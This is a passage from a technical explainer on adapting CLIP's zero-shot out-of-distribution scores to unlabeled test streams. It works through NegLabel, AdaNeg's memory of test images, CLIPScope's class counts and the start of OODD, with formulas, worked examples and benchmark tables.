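# Adapting CLIP's out-of-distribution scores to unlabeled test streams without training

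## Zero-shot outlier scores and the unlabeled test stream

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. Without this check, a classifier of dog breeds will assign some breed to a photograph of a bicycle, often with high confidence. Researchers call images that belong to one of the classes in-distribution (ID) and all others OOD images or outliers.

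Detectors of this kind long needed a network trained on labelled ID images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removed that need because a user can define the classes by writing their names. It can then score outliers "zero-shot", with no training on the task. Since 2024, several groups have let the detector adjust itself during use, based on the unlabeled images it receives. Most of these methods build on a score that compares each image with two lists of words.

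### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the training. Each step takes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairs. After training on 400 million captioned images, the encoders place a picture of a heron closer to the words "a photo of a heron" than to "a photo of a truck".

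Classification reuses these similarities. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns it into a vector $t_i$. For an image with vector $v$ and a list of $C$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply it favours the largest number, and this matters a lot with CLIP because the raw cosines occupy a narrow band. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, give typical cosines of around 0.3 for a matching pair and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 0.02 in cosine makes one label 1.02 times as probable as another. At 0.01, the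 same lead makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. CLIP learned its temperature during training, but its developers capped the multiplier on the cosines, $1/\tau$, at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01.

The shares add up to one whatever the image shows, so an image that fits no class still gets a full set of probabilities. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that CLIP labels as a bird because no name on the list fits better. The paper defines an outlier, or OOD image, as one that belongs to none of the classes on the user's list, regardless of what was in CLIP's training data. A tree is therefore an outlier for a list of birds even if CLIP's training captions mentioned thousands of trees.

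Maximum concept matching (MCM) scores an image by its largest softmax probability over the ID class names and rejects the image if that score falls below a threshold. The softmax temperature is set to 1, so the scores of different images lie very close together and only their order matters.

### Negative labels

MCM uses no words beyond the ID class names. Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, adds a long list of negative labels: words remote in meaning from every named class, which stand in for whatever unknown things may turn up. The negatives enter the denominator of the softmax, and the score is the share of the total that falls on the ID labels:

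$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(v,n_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $n_1,\dots,n_M$ are the text vectors of the $M$ negative labels. A high score speaks for ID, a low score for an outlier.

Suppose there are one ID label, two negatives and a temperature of 0.01, and an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the ID label and of 0.26 and 0.24 to the negatives. Dividing by the temperature gives 28, 26 and 24. Since a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, the score is $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-4}) = 1/1.154$, or about 0.87. If the similarity to the ID label drops by 0.06 to 0.22 and the other two stay the same, the score falls to $1/(1+e^{4}+e^{2})$, or about 0.02, which turns a confident acceptance into a confident rejection. Without the negatives, a softmax over the single ID label would give 1 in both cases.

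CLIP may split its probability between husky and malamute. Under MCM, this lowers the top probability and makes an ordinary dog look more like an outlier. NegLabel adds the two probabilities in its numerator, so confusion among the named classes does not lower the score.

The procedure chooses negatives from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each candidate word, it computes the cosine similarity with every ID class name. It ignores the nearest 5% of class names, so that one odd name cannot disqualify a word, and looks at how close the nearest remaining names are. It keeps the 10,000 words that are farthest away. This selection runs once, before any image arrives, and takes a few minutes on a single graphics card.

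With 10,000 negative words, some will match an ID image by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the words into 100 groups of 100, compute a score within each group and average the results. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.28 to its class name and 0.30 to one negative word, with every other word far below. A single softmax over all the words would give a score of about 0.12. With groups, only one of the 100 scores is low, and the average stays near 0.99. Averaging must also dilute a correct match between an outlier and its one fitting word, but grouping helped on balance in their ImageNet tests. With the detector set to accept 95% of ID images, grouping reduced the share of outliers wrongly accepted from 28.2% to 25.4%. Selecting distant words made a larger difference, since the same grouped score with random WordNet words accepted 34.7% of outliers.

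### Why a fixed word list can miss

NegLabel chooses its negatives using only the class names, so for a given list of classes it uses the same 10,000 words whether the outliers are mushrooms, street scenes or X-rays.

In *AdaNeg*, Zhang and Zhang (2024) measured how far such words can lie from the outliers that actually arrive. The ID classes came from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the outliers came from SUN, a collection of scenes. The measure is the NegLabel formula with the true labels of the SUN outliers in place of the negative labels, and the vector of a negative word in place of the image. A low value means that the vector is close to the real outlier classes and far from the ID classes. Zhang and Zhang compared the 1,000 most discriminative negative words with 1,000 vectors that their method had built from test images. The image-based vectors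 had consistently lower values.

That result deserves a small discount, because the image-based vectors came from a stream that contained SUN pictures, and it would be strange if they did not lie nearer to SUN's labels. The measure also needs the true outlier labels, so it can only diagnose a mismatch in hindsight. Still, the gap is there, and the baseline's uneven record is at least consistent with it: with one and the same word list, NegLabel lets through 1.9% of the outliers from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 43.6% of those from Textures, a collection of surface patterns. (Some of that spread surely comes from the pictures and not from the words.)

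When Jiang and colleagues lengthened the list from 10,000 negatives to 20,000 and then 50,000, the share of outliers accepted rose from 25.4% to 26.6% and 31.7%. The additional words lie closer to the ID classes, so they begin to match ID images as well. Mining for words far from the ID classes also tends to discard the names that would help most with near-OOD images. An outlier that closely resembles a named class, such as a dog breed missing from the ID classes, usually has a name close to that class too. Zhang and Zhang instead built the missing stand-ins from the test images themselves, which requires a detector that can use the test images as well as score them.

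### The stream setting

MCM and NegLabel score each image independently. The adaptive methods instead assume a test stream, a sequence of unlabeled images that mixes ID images and outliers in an unknown proportion. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) formalized this setting as "test-time OOD detection".

The detector starts with CLIP's two encoders, the class names and, usually, a list of negative labels. Unlabeled images then arrive one at a time or in batches, and the detector receives no feedback on whether its decisions were right. It must score each image, or each batch as a whole, on arrival, using only what has arrived so far. It cannot revise its early decisions after the stream ends.

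Between images, the detector may store feature vectors of past images, their scores, provisional labels it has assigned, or running counts and averages. Storage is rarely a problem, since a vector of 512 numbers, the size in the commonly used ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, takes up about two kilobytes. The provisional labels are a bigger problem because the detector bases them on its own scores. If a wrong score leads it to label an image as an outlier, the error stays in the stored data and can influence later decisions.

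Nearly all of these methods are described as "training-free", meaning that no gradient step changes the encoders' weights, the text prompts or the embeddings. Stored features and statistics may still change with every image, so a training-free detector can drift. Ming and colleagues use the term for MCM, which always gives the same image the same score, while Zhang and Zhang use it for AdaNeg, whose score for an image depends on the images that came before.

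### Metrics and benchmarks

Most papers report FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of the ID images. In a test with 1,000 ID images and 500 outliers, the threshold is set so that 950 ID images score above it. If 100 outliers also score above it, FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Detectors can rank differently on the two metrics because FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID images, whose scores fix the threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of ID images and outliers.

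Neither number measures what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a stream holds 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers, and a detector with an FPR95 of 25% uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. It flags 75 outliers and 500 ID images, so only about one alarm in eight is correct.

Both metrics also need the true labels, which the detector does not have. The evaluator collects the scores for the whole test, looks up which images were ID, and only then calculates the 95% threshold. A deployed detector has to fix its threshold in advance. Ming and colleagues advise choosing it so that a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, scores above it. This requires a sample of known ID images, but the appeal of the zero-shot approach is that the user supplies only class names. Adaptation makes the problem worse, because a threshold that suits the scores from an empty memory may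 not suit those from a full one. The published figures don't show this problem because they pool early and late scores and apply a single threshold to all of them.

Test data usually combine one whole dataset as ID with several others, which share no classes with it, as outliers. Jiang and colleagues report their main results on the Four-OOD benchmark, which uses ImageNet-1K as ID and subsets of iNaturalist, SUN, Places (another collection of scenes) and Textures as outliers. Most of these outliers are far-OOD images, which clearly differ from the named classes.

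OpenOOD, a shared test suite, adds harder cases. *OpenOOD* (2022) separated near-OOD sets, whose images differ from the ID data only in what they depict, from far-OOD sets, whose style or image type also differs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) acknowledges that this distinction is hard to draw from the labels when there are 1,000 varied ID classes, though detectors do perform much worse on the near-OOD sets. Version 1.5 uses the following two near-OOD sets.

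- SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which ImageNet-1K belongs.
- NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. According to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), its makers checked every image by hand for ImageNet-1K objects, because earlier outlier sets had contained some.

The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied selection from Open Images. OpenOOD v1.5 also reserves 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, so that developers don't have to tune on the test images. NegLabel, too, does much worse on the near sets, with an FPR95 of 69.5% compared with 23.7% on the far sets in Zhang and Zhang's runs.

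*A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that each test in such benchmarks normally mixes the ID images with outliers from a single other dataset. This favours detectors that learn from the test data, because a memory of past outliers fills up with images of one kind, and the next outlier will be of that kind too. Zhang and Zhang, for instance, start with an empty memory for each outlier dataset, but someone running a real system is not told when the type of outlier changes.

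### Earlier test-time detectors and caches

Detectors that learn from the test stream existed before CLIP versions of them. Yang and colleagues' AUTO uses an ordinary trained classifier and scores each image by its highest softmax probability. It sets two cut-offs from the mean and spread of that score on training images. When an image falls below the lower cut-off, AUTO presumes it is an outlier and takes several gradient descent steps on the network's last block to push the prediction for that image towards equal probabilities for all classes. An image above the upper cut-off replaces the stored example of its predicted class in a small bank, and the updates also train on this bank so that the network does not forget the ID classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, AUTO cut the average FPR95 of one network from 83.5% to 11.9%. A second network improved almost as much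 but lost about two points of classification accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found that the lower cut-off could at first mistake ID images for outliers and that these mistakes then disrupted the model, so they added a penalty for departing from the original predictions. In *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter method, RTL, which fits a linear regression between the features of the test images and the scores of an existing detector, then uses the fit to correct the scores. RTL also has an online variant. In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) question the assumption of a linear relation, arguing that hard outliers overlap with ID images in feature space.

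Feature memories were first used with CLIP for classification, to name the known classes more accurately under unfamiliar conditions. Tip-Adapter, as described in *BoostAdapter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), stores image features together with their labels. When a new image has a cosine similarity of $z$ to a stored feature, that feature's label receives a vote of $\alpha e^{-\beta(1-z)}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the memory and $\beta$ sets how quickly votes shrink as similarity falls. TDA (training-free dynamic adapter) fills such a cache from the test stream, using labels that CLIP itself predicted. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives TDA's prediction as the ordinary CLIP score plus the votes of a positive cache minus the votes of a negative cache. The negative cache holds images with uncertain predictions and is used to rule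 out some of the known classes; it has nothing to do with outliers. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison on four altered versions of ImageNet, TDA raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.9%. TPT reached 60.8% and takes more computation, because it tunes the text prompt by gradient descent for every test image. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the performance of cache-based methods depends strongly on how reliable the cached samples are. Unreliable samples are a greater risk for an outlier detector, which can't assume, as TDA can, that every image it stores belongs to one of the known classes.

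## AdaNeg: a memory of test images filed under labels

AdaNeg, short for adaptive negative proxies, keeps NegLabel's negative words and stores up to ten images from the test stream under each label. Zhang and Zhang compare each new image with the words and with proxies, which are vectors that combine a word with the images stored under it. The memory is an array with one row per label, ten slots per row and 512 numbers per slot, all initially zero. For ImageNet, it has 11,000 rows, 1,000 for the classes and 10,000 for the negative words.

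For each image, the algorithm computes a NegLabel score and uses it to decide whether to store the image in memory. It then builds the proxies from the updated memory, computes a second score from them and adds the two scores, all without computing gradients.

### Which images enter the memory

The gate has two settings, a threshold $\gamma$ and a gap $g$. NegLabel's score $S_{nl}$ runs from 0 for a clear outlier to 1 for a clear ID image, and the simplest rule would store everything below $\gamma$ on the negative side and everything else on the positive side. Zhang and Zhang found that this fills the memory with images that could be either, so they leave out a band around the threshold. An image enters the negative side if

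$$S_{nl}(v) < \gamma - g\gamma$$

and the positive side if

$$S_{nl}(v) \geq \gamma + g(1-\gamma)$$

Both settings are 0.5 by default, so the lower cut-off is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the upper one is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. AdaNeg still gives a final score to an image that scores from 0.25 up to 0.75, but doesn't store it in the memory. It would store every image if the gap were 0, and none on the negative side if the gap were 1, since no score lies below 0.

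A small difference in cosine similarity is enough to meet these cut-offs. In the simplest case of one ID label and one negative word, a score of 0.75 means that the ID label is three times as probable as the negative word. At NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, the ID label's cosine similarity needs to be only 0.011 higher. For comparison, the typical difference between a matching and a mismatched image-text pair is about 0.2.

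The gate is static. $S_{nl}$ depends only on the image and the fixed word list, so an image that passes at the start of the stream would also pass at the end. TANL, a later method with the same first author (Zhang, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Matters*), applies the same two inequalities to a score that the memory has already changed, which makes its gate adaptive.

### Filing and eviction

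When an image passes the gate, AdaNeg files it under the closest class name if it is a suspected ID image, or under the closest negative word if it is a suspected outlier. The word need not describe the image well, since it only has to be closer than the other 9,999 negative words. Its main use is to keep dissimilar outliers apart. A single average of forests, corridors and staircases might resemble none of them, but separate rows can hold an average for each.

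Some images inevitably end up in the wrong row. In Zhang and Zhang's runs, NegLabel classifies about 67% of ID images correctly, so the class name CLIP ranks highest is often wrong. Confusing two ID classes does limited harm, because a husky stored under "malamute" still counts towards ID. Storing an ID image under a negative word, or an OOD image under an ID class name, is worse. A husky stored under a negative word pulls that word's proxy towards huskies, which lowers the scores of other huskies.

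Once all ten slots of a label are full, a new image can only enter by displacing an old one. The algorithm keeps the entropy of every stored image, a measure of how undecided its NegLabel score was:

$$H(v) = -S_{nl}(v)\log S_{nl}(v) - (1-S_{nl}(v))\log(1-S_{nl}(v))$$

Entropy is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, a suspected outlier with a score of 0.20 has an entropy of 0.50, and one with a score of 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20. If the first has the highest entropy in a full row when the second arrives, the second replaces it. If a new image has a higher entropy than every image in the row, the algorithm discards it.

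Because of the gate, every image on the negative side has a score below 0.25, and in that range lower entropy means a lower score. A full negative row therefore holds the ten lowest-scoring images assigned to it so far, and a full positive row holds the ten highest-scoring ones. The entropy rule ignores how well an image fits its label, so an image with an extreme score can displace one that matches the label better. Stored images also do not expire with age. If a stream begins with many flowers and later contains only machinery, the flower images stay in their rows unless images with more extreme scores displace them. TANL, by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses first-in-first-out queues, in which new images replace the oldest ones.

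### From stored images to proxies

AdaNeg has two ways of turning a row into a proxy. The task-adaptive proxy is a plain average of the label's text vector $t_i$ and the image vectors $m_{i,1},\dots,m_{i,L}$ in its $L = 10$ slots, rescaled to length 1:

$$c_i^{ta} = \mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{1}{L+1}\left(t_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_{i,l}\right)\right)$$

Empty slots hold zeros, so they add nothing to the sum, and the rescaling cancels the division by 11. A label with no images therefore keeps its original text vector. After one image is added, the text and image vectors have equal weight, and once the row is full, the text vector has one-eleventh of the weight.

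The sample-adaptive proxy uses the same vectors but gives more weight to those that resemble the image $v$ under examination:

$$c_i^{sa} = \mathrm{norm}\left(\sum_{u} e^{-\beta(1-\cos(v,u))}\,u\right)$$

The sum runs over the text vector and the stored images of label $i$, and $\beta$ is 5.5. A stored image with a cosine of 1 gets a weight of 1, one with 0.8 gets 0.33, and one with 0.5 gets 0.06. Tip-Adapter uses the same exponential to weight its cached examples. With $\beta = 0$, all weights would be equal and the formula would reduce to the task-adaptive proxy.

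The word has little influence under this formula because CLIP's image vectors usually lie much closer to one another than to any text. Even a matching word, with a cosine of around 0.3, gets a weight of only 0.02. In rows that contain images, the sample-adaptive proxy is therefore effectively a weighted average of image vectors.

Both kinds of proxy go into NegLabel's formula in place of the text vectors, which gives a task-adaptive score $S_{ta}$ and a sample-adaptive score $S_{sa}$. The full method uses the sample-adaptive score and adds a tenth of it to the original one:

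$$S_{all}(v) = S_{nl}(v) + 0.1\,S_{sa}(v)$$

While the memory is empty, $S_{sa}$ equals $S_{nl}$ and the total is 1.1 times the NegLabel score, which leaves the order of the images unchanged. Later, the second term can add at most 0.1, so the memory cannot reverse the order of two images whose NegLabel scores differ by more than 0.1.

### One image through the calculation

Suppose the only ID class is "bison" and the negative words are "quarry" and "violin". The next image is an outlier showing brown boulders in a meadow, which look somewhat like a herd of bison. Its cosine similarity is 0.25 to "bison", 0.25 to "quarry" and 0.15 to "violin". Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives 25, 25 and 15, so the NegLabel score is $1/(1+1+e^{-10})$, or 0.50. This score lies between the two cut-offs, so AdaNeg does not store the image.

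It can still compare the image with what earlier images left in the memory. Two quarry photographs are already in the row for "quarry", and the new image has a cosine of 0.85 with one and 0.60 with the other. The row for "bison" holds one bison photograph, with a cosine of 0.65. The row for "violin" is empty. The vectors under "quarry" then have these weights:

| Vector under "quarry" | Cosine with the new image | Task-adaptive weight | Sample-adaptive weight |
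|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 |
| First photograph | 0.85 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Second photograph | 0.60 | 1 | 0.11 |

The cosine between the new image and a proxy is the weighted sum of the individual cosines, divided by the length of the summed vector. That length depends on how similar the stored vectors are to one another. Suppose the two quarry photographs have a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and every stored photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with its own word. For the plain average, the quarry proxy's cosines sum to 1.70 and the length is $\sqrt{3 + 2(0.60+0.28+0.28)} = 2.31$, so its cosine with the new image is 0.74. The bison proxy's is 0.56. With the sample-adaptive weights, the two values rise to 0.86 and 0.65, because the quarry photograph that best matches the new image dominates its row.

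Dividing by the temperature turns a cosine difference of 0.20 into a difference of 20. The sample-adaptive score is therefore about $1/(1+e^{20})$, which is effectively zero, and the final score stays at 0.50. A real but untypical bison photograph might also have a NegLabel score of 0.50. If it resembles the stored bison and none of the quarries, its adaptive score is close to 1 and its final score is 0.60. The memory thus correctly ranks the bison photograph above the first image, though NegLabel scored them equally.

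The example leaves out that the algorithm stores an image before it builds the proxies. When an image passes the gate, the memory used to build them may therefore already contain that image's vector.

### What each score contributes

Zhang and Zhang tested the three scores separately and in combination on OpenOOD, with ImageNet-1K as ID. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
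|---|---|---|
| NegLabel alone | 75.18 | 94.85 |
| Task-adaptive alone | 75.76 | 96.20 |
| Sample-adaptive alone | 76.03 | 96.35 |
| NegLabel + task-adaptive | 76.49 | 96.45 |
| NegLabel + sample-adaptive (full method) | 76.70 | 96.63 |

On far-OOD images, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing words with stored images. The plain average alone adds 1.35 points to NegLabel. On near-OOD images, the whole method adds 1.52 points, and almost half of that comes from combining the text score with the sample-adaptive score. The words and the stored images evidently make somewhat different mistakes there.

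The case for tailoring the proxies to each image is weaker. The table's last far-OOD figure is 96.63, but the paper's main results give 96.43 for the full method. The lower figure is probably correct, because it is the exact average of the results on the three far-OOD datasets listed in the appendix. If so, the sample-adaptive version has no advantage over the plain average on far-OOD images (96.43 against 96.45). It leads by 0.21 points on the near-OOD sets. The plain average is also simpler, so it is a reasonable place to start when building such a system.

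The published ablations do not compare the rows with a single pool of outliers, or the entropy rule with simpler ways to make room. They also don't separate the effect of stored ID images from that of stored outliers. The outliers may well account for most of the improvement, as the name "adaptive negative proxies" suggests, but the published numbers don't rule out a substantial contribution from the ID images.

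AdaNeg improves on NegLabel with more than one encoder. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Zhang and Zhang report an average FPR95 of 22.5% on the Four-OOD benchmark, while *Activation Matters* reports 30.7% for NegLabel. This difference of about eight points is slightly larger than the 6.5-point drop with the stronger ViT-B/16 encoder, from 25.4% to 18.9%.

### The gap and the other settings

A larger gap $g$ improves detection of far-OOD images but worsens detection of near-OOD images. Zhang and Zhang explain this by the scores that the two kinds of outlier receive. An image of a street scene usually scores far below 0.25 on a list of animals, so a large gap still lets plenty of such images into the memory while keeping doubtful ones out. Images of a dog breed missing from the list tend to score in the middle, so with a large gap few of them reach the memory, and the detector has little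 to learn from.

The gap could be set to suit the kind of outlier expected, but users usually don't know this in advance. Zhang and Zhang use 0.5 in all their experiments. The choice makes little difference in their tests, where AUROC varies across gaps by no more than roughly one and a half points on the near-OOD sets and half a point on the far-OOD sets. They ran this comparison on OpenOOD, which also provides part of their main results, so they did not choose the default independently of those results. *Activation Matters* also finds that a smaller gap works better for near-OOD images, and uses 0.2 as its default. With a threshold of 0.5, that would move the cut-offs to 0.4 and 0.6. AdaNeg also has a variant, AdaGap, that widens the gap on one side when the stream seems to consist mostly of images from the other.

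The threshold $\gamma$ works well between about 0.4 and 0.6. Performance rises with the number of slots per label, but so does the size of the memory, and ten slots is a compromise. The sharpness $\beta$ makes little difference over a wide range, which is consistent with the small gap between the task-adaptive and sample-adaptive scores.

The adaptive score has a default weight of 0.1, but Zhang and Zhang report that results stay robust from 0.01 to 1. At a weight of 0.01, the memory can change the order of two images only if their NegLabel scores differ by less than 0.01. If this weight gives most of the improvement, the improvement must come from reordering images with nearly identical NegLabel scores. There should be many such images, because the low temperature pushes scores towards the ends of the scale. For example, if an ID label has only one competing label and its cosine similarity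 to the image is higher by 0.05, the score is 0.993. If it is higher by 0.06, the score is 0.998.

### Speed and memory

On a single V100 graphics card with batches of 256 images, AdaNeg processes 476 images a second, compared with 592 for NegLabel and 625 for MCM. AdaNeg is about 20% slower than NegLabel, or roughly 0.4 milliseconds more per image. NegLabel compares each image with 11,000 vectors, while sample-adaptive proxies require comparing it with up to 121,000 (eleven per label) and then building 11,000 new proxies. The slowdown is modest because CLIP's image encoder takes most of the processing time. Methods that train prompts or extra networks do their additional computation before deployment. In Zhang and Zhang's comparison, LoCoOp, which learns its prompts from a few labelled images per class, needs nine hours of training and then runs as fast as MCM.

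Zhang and Zhang list the memory as a minor limitation and put it at 214.75 MB for ImageNet. Simple arithmetic confirms the figure. The array holds 11,000 labels with 10 slots of 512 numbers each, and a standard floating-point number takes 4 bytes:

$$11{,}000 \times 10 \times 512 \times 4 = 225{,}280{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

That is 225 MB in decimal units, or 214.84 MB if a megabyte is $1{,}024^2$ bytes. The remaining difference of 0.09 MB is about the size of five rows.

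This size grows with the word list but not with the length of the stream. Zhang and Zhang use 70,000 negative words for CIFAR-100 because a longer list gave better results there. The same calculation with 70,100 labels gives 1.4 GB, over six times as much as for ImageNet, although CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many classes.

Much of this space stays empty in the standard tests. The stream for Zhang and Zhang's main SUN result contains 90,000 images, fewer than the 110,000 slots in the ImageNet memory, so even a gate that stored every image could not fill it. The images are also concentrated in a small part of the array. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each negative word receives on images from an outlier dataset, and found that a few words receive much of it while most receive very little. A version that reserved space only for occupied slots should therefore need far less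 memory, though its data structure would be less regular.

### Combination with trained prompts

AdaNeg needs text vectors for the ID classes and the negatives, which in principle can come from any source. Zhang and Zhang also ran it on top of two methods that improve those vectors by training.

NegPrompt, from *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out of Distribution Detection* (2024), learns negative prompts from ID images alone. A learned prompt is a sequence of vectors that replaces the words in a template such as "a photo of a". *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes NegPrompt's two training stages. The first learns positive prompts for the classes. The second freezes them and trains several negative prompts per class to lie far from ID images, stay at a suitable similarity to the positive prompts, and differ from one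 another. LAPT, by the same first and last authors as AdaNeg, instead tunes its prompts on training images it collects automatically.

The table gives FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark, with AdaNeg on ordinary prompts in the first column of figures for comparison.

| Outliers | AdaNeg | NegPrompt | NegPrompt + AdaNeg | LAPT | LAPT + AdaNeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.59 | 6.76 | 3.87 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
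| SUN | 9.50 | 23.41 | 11.35 | 20.59 | 9.98 |
| Places | 34.34 | 28.32 | 25.45 | 35.38 | 30.47 |
| Textures | 31.27 | 34.57 | 29.79 | 40.11 | 24.25 |
| Average | 18.92 | 23.27 | 17.62 | 24.29 | 16.32 |

The memory improves both methods on all four datasets, by 5.7 points on average for NegPrompt and 8.0 points for LAPT. The largest relative gain is on SUN, where it roughly halves the share of outliers that each method accepts, much as it does for NegLabel.

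In the other direction, trained prompts add less to AdaNeg. NegPrompt lowers its average by 1.3 points and LAPT by 2.6. The benefit comes from Places and Textures, the two datasets on which AdaNeg alone does worst. On SUN, AdaNeg does slightly better with ordinary prompts than with either kind of trained prompt, and on iNaturalist NegPrompt makes it noticeably worse. The combined systems are also no longer training-free, since the prompts have to be trained before the first test image arrives.

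## CLIPScope, OODD and DCAC: class counts, a ranked queue and per-class caches

AdaNeg reserves memory for 110,000 image vectors. CLIPScope, from the same year, stores only the number of images CLIP has assigned to each class so far. OODD and DCAC also store image vectors, but neither organizes them by negative word.

### CLIPScope: a count for every class

Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, lower an image's score if CLIP has often predicted the same class before. The score is

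$$S(x) = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}$$

The first factor, $p_1$, is the MCM score at a temperature of 0.01, and the second, $p_2$, is the NegLabel score without grouping. The divisor $p_0$ is the share of past images that CLIP assigned to the same class as the current one. Every class starts with a count of 1, so at first the division affects all images equally. After scoring an image, the detector adds 1 to the count of its class, whether or not it accepted the image.

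The formula imitates Bayes' rule, under which the probability that an image is ID, given that CLIP chose class $i$, equals

$$\frac{P(\text{class } i \mid \text{ID})\;P(\text{ID})}{P(\text{class } i)}$$

Fu and colleagues use $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ as rough estimates of the three terms. The result can run into the hundreds, so it is not a probability, but detection depends only on how it ranks the images.

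Suppose the class counts total 10,000, with 200 for "lakeside" and 5 for "accordion". The values of $p_0$ are then 0.02 and 0.0005. Two images arrive, one assigned to each class, and both have $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, so the product is 0.72 for each. The lakeside image scores $0.72/0.02 = 36$ and the accordion image scores $0.72/0.0005 = 1{,}440$. The correction is strong, since the accordion image's product could drop to 0.018 before the two scores were equal.

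Fu and colleagues treat an often-predicted class as suspicious. They argue that, without other information, an image is equally likely to be an outlier whichever class CLIP assigns it to, so the most-predicted classes will also collect the most outliers. Those classes would then contain more outliers, but if the share of outliers is the same in every class, the count gives no information about whether the next image is one. A better justification is that ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over its 1,000 classes, while scenes from SUN are likely to be assigned to a few classes such as "lakeside", so an unusually high count does point to outliers. Fu and colleagues' measurements show that the share of outliers varies considerably between classes.

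The correction could reduce accuracy if users photograph many lakes, because real lakeside images would then lower one another's scores. Fu and colleagues ran a related test in which the detector was given all 1,000 class names but the stream contained ID images from only some of the classes. AUROC fell from 96.0% to 94.9% with 10 classes present, 93.9% with 20 and 93.3% with 100. The 96.0% figure matches their result for streams in which all outliers come first, the best order for CLIPScope, so the loss could be larger in a mixed stream.

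### What the counts contribute

The table shows the average FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark, with and without the division by $p_0$.

| Numerator | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 61.6 | 22.2 |
| $p_2$ | 43.1 | 23.0 |
| $p_1 p_2$ | 35.4 | 20.9 |

The counts matter more than the negative words. With counts but no negative words, the detector accepts 22.2% of outliers, and adding 10,000 words lowers this only to 20.9%. The 22.2% may be slightly too low, since the same results also appear in a supplementary table for the outliers-first order. Part of CLIPScope's gain also makes up for a weak starting point. NegLabel, with its groups and more distant words, accepts 25.4% of outliers without any counts, so CLIPScope improves on it by about 4.5 points.

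CLIPScope also selects its words differently, taking both the 5,000 WordNet nouns farthest from the class names and the 5,000 nearest. The near words are meant to match near-OOD images. Average FPR95 is 21.6% with only the near words and 24.2% with only the far words.

Near words can be synonyms of class names. To check whether this does harm, Fu and colleagues added all 1,000 class names to the negatives, and FPR95 stayed at about 20.4%. This is a weak test because adding every class name once changes $p_2$ to $p_2/(1+p_2)$, which keeps the images in the same order by $p_2$. Real synonyms would affect only some classes.

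The counts take time to become useful. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, average FPR95 fell from 25.5% for a stream of 200 images to 18.3% for one of 2,400. According to Fu and colleagues, performance levels off at roughly 1,200 outliers.

### OODD: a queue of the most outlying images

Yang and colleagues designed OODD, presented at CVPR 2025, mainly for ordinary classifiers whose training images are available. Before deployment, it builds a dictionary of ID features from those images. It cuts four random crops from each image and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. Within each class, it then keeps the half of these crops with the highest confidence.

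When a test image arrives, OODD computes its cosine similarity with every entry in the ID dictionary and takes the $K$-th largest value as a first score, $S_{in}$ (the $K$-th nearest neighbour rule). Suppose an outlier's three highest similarities are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.58. With $K=1$, a single chance match would give it a score of 0.95, but with $K=3$ it gets 0.58. Yang and colleagues use $K=10$ for CIFAR-100 and $K=100$ for ImageNet.

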